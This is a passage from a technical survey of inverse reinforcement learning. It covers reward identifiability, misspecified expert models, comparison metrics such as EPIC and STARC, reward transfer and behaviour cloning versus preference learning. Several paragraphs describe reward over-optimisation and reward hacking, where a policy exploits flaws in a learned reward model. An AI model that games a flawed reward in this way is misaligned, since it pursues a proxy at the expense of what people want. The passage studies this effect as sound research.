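Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim about realistic pairs with qualitative arguments and state it as a conjecture. The flipped pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because it adds only a couple of minus signs to the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but neither change excludes the flipped pair.

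They conclude that some assumption about the planner or the reward has to come from outside the observed behaviour. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Asking the driver doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also an action, and interpreting it requires an assumption about the driver's honesty and self-knowledge.

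The process that led to a choice might supply some of the missing information. In one example from the literature, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think she has the stronger hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. We could tell these opposite motives apart by looking at how she estimated her chances, provided we knew what each step of her reasoning referred to.

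Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with data, will be enough. Later theoretical work has partly established how wrong an assumption can be before the recovered reward becomes useless.

### Which wrong assumptions do harm?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a method that assumes the expert chooses actions by one rule when the expert actually follows another. They ask whether, with unlimited data, the method learns a reward that has the same best policies as the true one. A stricter test is whether the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

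The Bayesian IRL model, in which choice probabilities depend on ordinary Q-values, is the most robust. It recovers the correct optimal policies from any expert who tries every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, even if the expert doesn't follow the exponential formula. This is a fairly weak assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann wanted. It rules out the driver who picks the worst option, but also experts with a systematic bias, who may choose a worse action most of the time.

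The soft version of the model is less robust to mistakes, because even an expert who fits it exactly may take a worse action most often. If one road leads to a single route with a reward of −10 and another leads to ten routes with a reward of −11 each, the second road has a soft Q-value of −11 + log 10, or about −8.7, and the expert usually takes it. For both versions, the ranking of all policies is sure to be correct only if the mistake is in the temperature, and a method that assumes a perfect expert is not robust to any mistake.

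Mistakes about the task are more dangerous. If a method assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, none of the standard models guarantees that it will infer a reward with the right optimal policies. In 2022 Skalse and Abate thought that nearly correct values would presumably lead to similar policies, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards after removing differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more for some true rewards.

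For example, suppose a loan pays 100 now and costs 111.22 one step later. An expert with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at 100 − 0.9 × 111.22, or about −0.1, and so slightly prefers to decline. A method that is given the 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers a cost of 110, because 100 − 0.91 × 110 is also −0.1. With the expert's real discount factor, a cost of 110 would make the loan worth +1, so a machine that combined that factor with the inferred cost would accept the loan.

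The error is large because two big amounts nearly cancel. More generally, if the expert's discount factor is $\gamma$ and the method assumes $\hat\gamma$, one of the rewards that fits a noisily rational expert is

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(\gamma-\hat\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

A small error therefore matters most when the values of future states are large compared with the differences between actions.

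These theorems prove that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. In the three-square corridor, fixing the reward for waiting at zero gave a prize of 22.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. Assuming a discount factor of 0.91 instead gives 25.5, which is 11% too high but leaves the best policy unchanged. As Skalse and Abate point out, limiting the set of rewards considered can also remove bad cases, though only if the true reward stays in the set.

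They also proved that tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the recovered ranking. A driver who takes a toll road on 50.25% of trips slightly likes it, with a weight of 0.01, and one who takes it on 49.75% slightly dislikes it. An observer could confuse the two after any realistic number of trips. I worry less about this result than about the others, because a driver who barely cares loses little from the mistake.

 

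### When a known mistake helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan found that some kinds of irrational behaviour reveal more about the reward than optimal behaviour does, if the method models the irrationality correctly.

In the corridor, as before, a perfect planner always moves, whether the reward is a prize of 1 for entering G or a small penalty for waiting. An expert that considers only the next reward lingers at A when the prize is at G, because moving and waiting both earn 0 immediately. With the penalty, the expert moves at once. If we know that the expert is short-sighted, we can tell from its behaviour at A which reward is right.

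If we mistakenly assume that the demonstrator plans perfectly, we infer the wrong reward from the same behaviour. To explain the dawdling, we must then add a reward of 0.09 for waiting at A, which exactly offsets the value lost by reaching the prize one step later.

### Experts who fall short

Even when nobody can say how the experts go wrong, it may be possible to rank their demonstrations from worst to best. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns from such rankings. It fits a reward function that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher returns. If demonstrations $i$ and $j$ have returns $R_i$ and $R_j$ under that function, the model's probability of ranking $i$ above $j$ is $e^{R_i}/(e^{R_i}+e^{R_j})$.

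Suppose three drivers miss one, two and three turns, and someone ranks them in that order from best to worst. A penalty for each missed turn explains the ranking. It also gives the highest return to a trip with no missed turns, which none of them drove, so a learner can surpass its best demonstrator. Maximum-entropy IRL would instead train the learner to match the drivers' average of two missed turns.

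Rankings don't help when experts are equally good at different things. Kim and colleagues handle that case by extending the feasible reward set to imperfect experts. Someone declares, for each expert $k$, an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that expert falls short of the best possible return. The earlier inequalities for $v$ still apply to every action, which makes $v$ at least as large as the best achievable value. The requirement that the expert's actions satisfy them with equality gives way to

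$$(1-\gamma)\Big(\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)]-\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\Big)\le\epsilon_k$$

where $d_k$ is the expert's occupancy measure. A reward has to satisfy this condition for all the experts at once. From the rewards that remain, the method picks the one that most favours the experts' average behaviour over a poor baseline policy, such as random choice.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one experiment, each expert knew about a single portal and ignored the other 19. The researchers measured how far the true best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of experts rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because pooling the data makes each portal look unattractive when most experts ignore it.

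In a second test, a language model learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of the five experts could use only one tool correctly. The model scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one expert and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The results depend heavily on the declared limits, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose rules out few rewards. The theorem for groups without a near-optimal expert requires some experts' real shortfalls to be close to their declared limits. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by validation performance, which requires some independent way to tell good behaviour from bad.

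### A closure that the data omit

An expert can also look irrational because the researcher lacks information the expert has. Suppose a driver can take a short road to work, with a total reward of −10, or a long one, with −12. When both are open, this noisily rational driver takes the short road on 88% of trips. Roadworks then close the short road on half the days. The driver hears about each closure on the radio, but the dataset contains only the routes taken.

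The short road's share of trips falls to 44%. A standard maximum-entropy method that treats both roads as always open infers a reward difference of log(0.44/0.56), or −0.24, when the true difference is +2. The inferred reward therefore includes a penalty of 2.24 on the short road that isn't part of the driver's true reward. Observing more trips would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Once the roadworks end, a planner using this reward would send the driver the long way round.

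*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, though the records are equally consistent with doctors who always chose correctly.

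Benac and colleagues ask how much hidden information it would take to make the experts look nearly optimal. Their method first fits one shared reward to the recorded data and freezes it. It then gives each trajectory $n$ its own adjustments:

$$r_n(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_k\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

Here $x$ is the recorded part of the state, and $\bar r$ is the shared reward. The function $\kappa$ is largest near the point $\mu_k$, so each number $z_{n,k,a}$ changes the reward for one action in one region. Training fits small adjustments to explain the remaining actions, and their average total size is the measure of missing information.

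In simulated navigation, a hidden left-or-right instruction determined where the expert turned. The measure was 1.2 with one turn, 1.1 when one instruction governed two turns, and 2.7 when each turn had its own instruction. It therefore followed the amount of hidden information more closely than the number of turns. Benac and colleagues also hid features from a cancer simulator and from real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure:

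| Data | Recorded features | Actions matched by standard IRL | Matched with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | All but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two types of tissue | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
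| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The sizes of the adjustments are better evidence than the accuracies. The method fits 120 numbers to each intensive-care stay, one for each of four possible treatments in each of 30 regions, so it should match more of the recorded actions whether or not the doctors had extra information. But the adjustments shrank when useful features became available and hardly changed when weak ones did, as they should if they measure missing information.

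The method doesn't correct the shared reward. In the roadworks example, the false penalty on the short road would stay in $\bar r$, and the adjustments would be added to it. The method also assumes that the experts were nearly optimal, so it attributes a doctor's real mistakes to missing information. Benac and colleagues recommend the method for judging how far to trust a dataset.

### Beliefs that are false

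Sometimes the expert has the wrong information. Suppose the short road takes 10 minutes when open and 30 when closed, and the long road always takes 14. A driver who believes that the short road is closed half the time expects it to take 20 minutes and avoids it. In fact it is closed on only 10% of days, so it takes 12 minutes on average. A method that assumes the driver's beliefs are accurate has to infer that the driver dislikes the short road enough to accept at least 2 extra minutes to avoid it. It would then wrongly predict that the driver will keep avoiding the road after learning the true odds.

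Economists call the assumption of accurate beliefs "rational expectations". Rawat and Rust note that methods which learn directly from recorded transitions also make this assumption, even though they never model beliefs. In Skalse and Abate's terms, a false belief is an error in the transition probabilities, and the standard models have no guarantee under such errors.

We can't tell from choices alone whether someone has an unusual preference or a false belief, but if we know one from another source, we can sometimes infer the other. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By fixing the reward and placing some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could infer how servers thought serve direction affected their chances, and they attribute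 the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Mu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about people in laboratory experiments, whose beliefs departed from Bayes' rule.

Fixing the reward makes sense in tennis, where players clearly want to win. But a server might also be saving energy for later games. The assumed reward leaves that out, so the method could wrongly attribute a sensible choice to a false belief.

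## How can a recovered reward be tested?

Most papers on IRL score a method by the true return of the policy trained alongside the recovered reward. A good score is weak evidence that the reward could train another learner, as the retraining experiments with AIRL and TRIRL showed.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had already found this problem with AIRL. In a simple maze, a policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. The policies trained alongside AIRL's state-only and state-action rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call these "relearning failures" and also found them in rewards learned from preferences. Their severity could depend on the reward model's design and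 on the trajectories it learned from.

Training a new policy from scratch is a fairer test, but a good reward fails if the reinforcement learning algorithm can't optimise it, and a bad reward can pass by luck. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, so the reward passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C instead of B.

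### Measuring the distance to a known reward

Benchmark designers know the true reward, so they can compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because shaping and rescaling can make equivalent rewards look very different. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes those differences first:

1. **Remove the shaping.** Replace each reward with

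$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. If shaping has lowered every reward from $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, it has also lowered the average reward from $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for $s'$ works the same way.

2. **Remove the scale.** Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions.
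3. **Convert it to a distance**, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent loses by optimising one instead of the other. The bound holds even in untested environments, as long as the sampled transitions cover what the best policies for both rewards would do.

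That condition is hard to check, and EPIC can fail badly without it. The researchers built a reward called Mirage that equals the true maze reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on the expert's transitions and 0.017 on those of a randomly moving agent, since neither often goes near the spot. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397.

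EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, because it draws $s$ and $s'$ independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward is not trained on such transitions and may be inaccurate on them.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the environment's real transitions instead. One way to do this is to fix any policy $\pi$ and replace the reward with

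$$c(r)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

This is the advantage of each action over $\pi$, the same calculation used earlier to select a reward from a reference policy. It removes redistribution as well as shaping. The method then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between the two.

A STARC distance between the learned reward and the true reward bounds the loss in true return from switching to a policy that the learned reward ranks higher. As a fraction of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, this loss is at most a constant times the distance for every such switch, and at least another constant times the distance for some switch. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

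EPIC guarantees neither. Its bound on the loss grows with the size of the rewards, which can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same return. It can also assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC metric and 0.78 for EPIC. In larger tasks, the distance must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In Reacher, a simulated arm, the distance between the true reward and a reshaped copy should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90, where the maximum is 2. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target and 1.38 for a random reward. The three rewards were in the right order, so estimates can rank candidate rewards, but they can't show that the best candidate is good.

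### Changing the environment

A STARC distance of zero holds only for the transition probabilities used to compute it. In the three-square corridor, the original reward was 1 for entering G. The reshaped reward was 0 for "move", −0.09 for "wait" at A and −0.1 for "wait" at B. Swapping the effects of the two actions would make "move" leave the agent in place and "wait" take it one square towards G.

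In the swapped corridor, an agent trained on the original reward learns to choose "wait" twice and reaches G. Under the reshaped reward, "wait" is still penalized and "move" is not, so the agent chooses "move" forever and never leaves its square. With a uniformly random $\pi$, the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0 in the original corridor and 0.98 in the swapped one. A distance of 1 would mean that the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. EPIC gives a distance of 0.42 in the original corridor if we weight all states and actions equally. This is a useful warning if the reward will also be used elsewhere, but a false alarm if it will only be used in that corridor.

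The reshaped reward fails because we recorded the shaping as a property of the action. If we instead calculate the shaping from the square where the agent lands, "wait" at A earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 and "move" earns −0.09, and the agent reaches G again. A learner trained in only one environment has no basis for choosing the second version, because both versions give the same reward for every transition it can observe.

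This was the reason for AIRL's state-only reward. Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, froze it, and trained a new policy on it in a changed one. In the first task, they moved a maze wall so that the way round was on the right instead of the left. In the second, they shrank and disabled two legs of the four-legged Ant, which then had to find a new way to move forwards. These are the average scores over five runs:

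| Method | Changed maze | Disabled Ant |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |
| New policy, AIRL's state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| New policy, AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The state-only reward worked almost perfectly in the maze. On Ant, the robot trained with it scored less than half as much as one trained with the true reward, though it learned to crawl on its two remaining legs.

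Later tests were less favourable to AIRL. When Gleave and colleagues tried the state-only version in the same kind of maze, new policies averaged −22.7 after the wall moved, compared with −6.6 for the true reward. In 2026, Diwan and colleagues compared AIRL with their own method, TRIRL, on a scale where the expert scores 1:

| Change | TRIRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped maze | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Ant with disabled legs | 0.89 | 0.42 |
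| Half-Cheetah in a headwind | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Half-Cheetah in Martian gravity | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Only a fraction of the AIRL runs learned anything useful, which may explain why five runs in the original study looked so much better. The TRIRL results show that a learned reward can still work after the environment changes, but the Martian result shows that this depends heavily on what the change is.

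A better algorithm can't supply information that the demonstrations lack. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals, so more demonstrations from the same environments don't reduce it.

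In one experiment, each method was given 100 demonstrations in small random environments, and its worst loss was measured across 1,000 new ones. The loss was 0.182 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.032 when they came from ten in rotation, and 0.029 when an algorithm chose the most informative of the ten each time. The choice of environments mattered more when the ten were less evenly varied, with corresponding losses of 0.244, 0.196 and 0.126.

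Behaviour cloning in a single environment lost 0.151 and 0.200 on the two sets, less than IRL in a single environment, so a recovered reward doesn't always transfer better than a copied policy. These tasks had only 20 states, and nobody has shown how large the gap would be for robots or language models.

### Optimising harder

A learned reward can also fail without any change to the environment. It is most accurate near the data it was fitted to, but a strong optimiser searches for high rewards everywhere, including where the learned reward is mistakenly high.

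Suppose a learned reward is exactly right for 999 of every 1,000 responses that a language model writes, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining response gets 2 but is really worth 0. We let the model write several responses and keep the one with the highest learned reward. On average, this gives:

| Responses to choose from | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
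| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

Moderate selection nearly doubles the true reward, but strong selection lowers it below its starting level. Checking the reward on 100 random responses would miss the flaw nine times out of ten, so high accuracy on a test set is poor evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

Measuring this effect with people would require many judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. They trained a smaller reward model on the gold model's preferences, then optimised a policy to maximise the smaller model's score. That score almost always keeps rising, while the gold score improves only at first. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) likewise describes a true reward that rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more data reduced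 the problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments but didn't remove it. These rewards came from preferences, but a reward fitted to demonstrations can fail in the same way, as PARED's did when its discriminator was frozen and responses kept getting longer.

The usual remedy is to refit the reward on the learner's latest behaviour. In the example above, someone would notice the worthless response once the optimiser started choosing it, and the next version of the reward would score it correctly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this over several rounds of new preferences and retraining. Over-optimisation tended to shrink as the reward models improved, but each round helped less than the last. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover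 from early over-optimisation, even though the reward had improved.

Refitting therefore helps the policy in training, but the resulting reward may not be suitable for training other policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this by training new policies from scratch on repaired rewards. The new policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training continued for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the repair, which limits how much they optimise the reward.

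Refitting to demonstrations alone seems to leave even more of the problem in place, because a discriminator learns only which of the learner's behaviours are unlike the expert's, whereas new preferences show which are worse. Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards were reasonable for the transitions its own learner made but not for those of a learner just starting to train. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods overfit to the demonstrations and give little guidance in states the demonstrations don't cover. In these cases, the refitted reward works for the first learner but fails for the next one. A convincing test would freeze the final reward, train several new policies on it, and continue training well past the point where their true return levels off.

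### When nobody knows the true reward

With people, animals and open-ended text, there is no true reward to compare the recovered reward with, or to score a new policy by. We can still test the recovered reward by predicting behaviour that the method hasn't seen, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi routes. In the original environment, this tests the reward together with the assumption about how the demonstrator chooses, and it can't distinguish rewards that imply the same behaviour.

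Predicting behaviour after a change is much more informative than predicting it under the same conditions. For example, the detours that drivers take after a bridge closes can rule out some of the rewards that fitted their old trips. This is probably the best available test for people and animals. However, a wrong prediction could be due to the reward, the assumptions about the drivers' beliefs or the model of their choices, and it can be hard to tell which. A correct prediction supports the reward only for changes of that kind.

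Researchers can also compare recovered rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different methods and datasets by EPIC distance, arguing that a reward many methods agree on is more likely to be right. Strong disagreement shows that at least some of the rewards are wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because methods that all assume a noisily rational expert will make the same mistake when the expert isn't noisily rational.

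They also suggest fitting a stand-in for the true reward to a large set of human judgements. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. But nobody can measure that second distance without the true reward.

Inspecting a recovered reward can reveal errors that are not apparent from a policy's good behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined rewards learned from images of small grid worlds. One learned reward gave very different values from the true reward after a second goal appeared, yet policies trained on the learned and true rewards had almost identical returns. The inspection also helped identify a new environment in which the learned reward would fail completely. Inspection works best when a researcher already suspects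 a particular flaw, and it can miss flaws that nobody thought to look for. An outside measurement, such as dopamine in mice, can add support for a recovered reward if there is independent reason to think that the measurement tracks reward.

For open-ended text, people could compare the optimised model's responses from several points in training, including some long after the learned reward has passed its usual level, without knowing which version wrote each one. The reward has failed if their ratings fall while it keeps rising. If both keep rising, the reward has held up for this model, these prompts and this much training, as far as the judges can tell good writing from writing that merely impresses them.

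## When is recovering a reward better than copying behaviour or asking for preferences?

Recovering a reward requires a model of how the expert chooses, usually a lot of reinforcement learning, and tests that are hard to run. Behaviour cloning needs none of these. The classical argument against cloning is that its mistakes compound.

### Small errors on long tasks

When a driving policy trained to copy an expert takes a wrong turn, it ends up on a street the expert never used. It has no training data there and is likely to go wrong again, unlike an ordinary classifier, whose mistake on one example doesn't affect the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from these compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

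Suppose a task has $H$ steps worth up to 1 point each. The cloned policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and never recovers. A mistake at step $t$ then costs up to $H-t+1$ points, so the expected loss is at most

$$\epsilon\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this loss is about 5 points over 100 steps and 20 over 200. The loss can never exceed $H$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the general bound as the smaller of $H$ and $\epsilon H^2$, up to a constant.

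IRL with a simulator can reduce this problem because the learner practises in the states that its own mistakes lead to. If the recovered reward is accurate in those states, the learner can correct its mistakes.

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, though, and doesn't account for how much data is needed to lower that rate. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst case, a single demonstration is enough to learn the task perfectly.

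Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further and proved that cloning can avoid quadratic growth altogether. An average error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps could mean one mistake in 10% of trips, or 100 mistakes in 0.1% of trips. The first pattern can ruin a hundred times as many trips. Cloning with the log loss, which is also the SFT loss, fits the probability of whole trajectories, and this limits the share of trips that contain any mistake at all. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

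$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible return, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrations. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.4% of $R$, however long the task. If every step can earn a point, $R$ itself grows with $H$, so the loss grows linearly.

This result requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that every step use the same parameters, as in a language model. If each step has its own parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and the quadratic growth returns.

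The guarantee is weaker for a noisily rational expert, who doesn't always take the same action. The loss may shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow quadratically when every step earns a reward. But Foster and colleagues prove that even an algorithm that can question the expert during training can't avoid this worst case.

In experiments with rewards rescaled so that longer tasks were not worth more, the loss did not grow with task length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow when a model had to close sequences of brackets, apparently because longer sequences require a more complex policy. The theory also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the log loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that this isn't possible for policy classes such as neural networks, and that the effect of the remaining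 errors seems to be unstudied.

Copying is harder when actions are continuous, because a learned steering angle, unlike a choice between left and right, is always slightly off. Foster and colleagues' measure of error treats two deterministic policies with slightly different angles as completely different, so their bound is useless here. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves.

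Their proof uses two physical systems that a learner can't distinguish from the demonstrations. The corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other, so any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will fail in one of them. The result also applies to IRL without further interaction, because it depends only on the form of the final policy. Predicting several actions at a time, using a more complex random policy or collecting more varied demonstrations can help. The exponential growth is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot showed no sign of it despite having continuous actions.

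The classical argument for IRL therefore applies more narrowly. IRL protects against compounding errors because the policy interacts with the environment during training, so fitting and optimising a reward without interaction doesn't generally give this protection. Interaction matters most when actions are continuous or when the policy can't fully represent the expert. The argument is weakest for language models, which choose among discrete tokens and use the same parameters at every step.

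### Why train on a reward computed from the same data?

The data processing inequality implies that a reward fitted to demonstrations can't contain more information about the expert's goals than the demonstrations do. A robot that trains on the reward still gains information about how the world responds to its actions, but a language model has nothing similar to learn, because each new token is added to the end of the text. It is therefore unclear why fitting a reward and then training a language model on it should work better than fitting the policy directly.

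Recovering a reward first does not always give a better policy than training the policy directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that both methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions and training optimises both perfectly.

In their experiments, fitting a reward model first still worked better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons between pairs of summaries. One version fitted the policy directly to the comparisons with DPO. The other first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Both versions started from the same model and used the same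 settings. The version with a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of data varied.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good reward function can be easier to learn than a good policy. Judging a path through a maze requires knowing only whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing the right direction in every cell. Limited data may therefore be enough to find a simple reward that is roughly right, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Reinforcement learning uses new samples to compute which policy the reward implies, but these samples add no information about what people want.

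This resembles Ng and Russell's argument that a reward often describes a task more briefly than a policy does. But here the reward model is as large as the policy, so the argument also depends on neural networks needing less data to learn simpler functions, whatever the size of the network. Swamy and colleagues cite several possible reasons for this but don't settle on one.

Their account predicts that a reward model much smaller than the policy can still judge well, and a small one was almost as good as a larger one at picking the best of several summaries. It also predicts that the advantage disappears when judging is as hard as writing. When summaries were only two words long, the reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most. It gave no improvement when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. Computing that score requires the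 reference, which could be copied as the summary, so judging is no easier than writing.

With unlimited data, the advantage of recovering a reward should vanish, because the data would determine the right policy everywhere. A preference for simple rewards does harm if what people want is complicated, since training then optimises the wrong goal.

These experiments used comparisons, and the evidence for demonstrations is less direct. PARED did better than SFT trained on the same demonstrations, but its reward also used another model's ratings.

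### Choosing between two options

Comparisons fit into the same model of choice as demonstrations. If a noisily rational expert could give any response $y$ to a prompt, the probability of each would be $e^{r(y)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r(y')}$ over all possible responses. If we offer only responses A and B, that sum has two terms:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

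This is the Bradley–Terry model, which T-REX also applies to ranked demonstrations. A demonstration is one choice from everything the expert could have done, and a comparison is one choice from two options. In both cases, training fits the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Comparisons can reveal how bad options rank, which demonstrations rarely do. A learner needs this ranking when it has strayed from the expert's path. Suppose three routes have rewards of 0, −8 and −9. A noisily rational driver takes the second about once in 3,000 trips and the third about once in 8,000, so it would take many thousands of trips to learn which is worse. If we ask the driver to compare those two routes, the driver picks the better one 73% of the time, so a few dozen answers are probably enough.

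Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, and only about the options compared. If both responses are bad, the comparison doesn't show what a good one would look like. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes comparisons as typically cheaper to collect than demonstrations. Sun argues that demonstrations are often the better choice, because comparisons can be very noisy, privacy rules may prevent people from sharing text with annotators, and the Bradley–Terry model may rarely hold.

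Fitting a single reward to people's preferences can fail when they disagree. Suppose three people rank three responses, from best to worst, as C, A, B; as B, C, A; and as A, B, C. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single reward can produce this cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Nash learning from human feedback instead learns the probability that people prefer one response to another, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this example, it would choose each response a third of the time. Demonstrations don't solve the problem either, because if each person wrote their favourite response, we would have one example of each and no sign of the cycle.

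DPO defines an implicit reward as a scaled log-ratio of the policy to the starting model. It puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the comparisons in one round of supervised training. This saves memory and requires no new samples, but the comparisons have to cover the responses that matter. Suppose the starting model gives A and B 50% probability each and never gives C, and the data show only that people prefer A to B. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for A and B, so training can move probability from B to C without penalty, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would rule out C.

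### Learning from both

Since demonstrations and comparisons both depend on a reward, one reward can be fitted to both. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes a method called AIHF, which maximises

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pref}}\big[\log P_r(y_w\succ y_l)\big]$$

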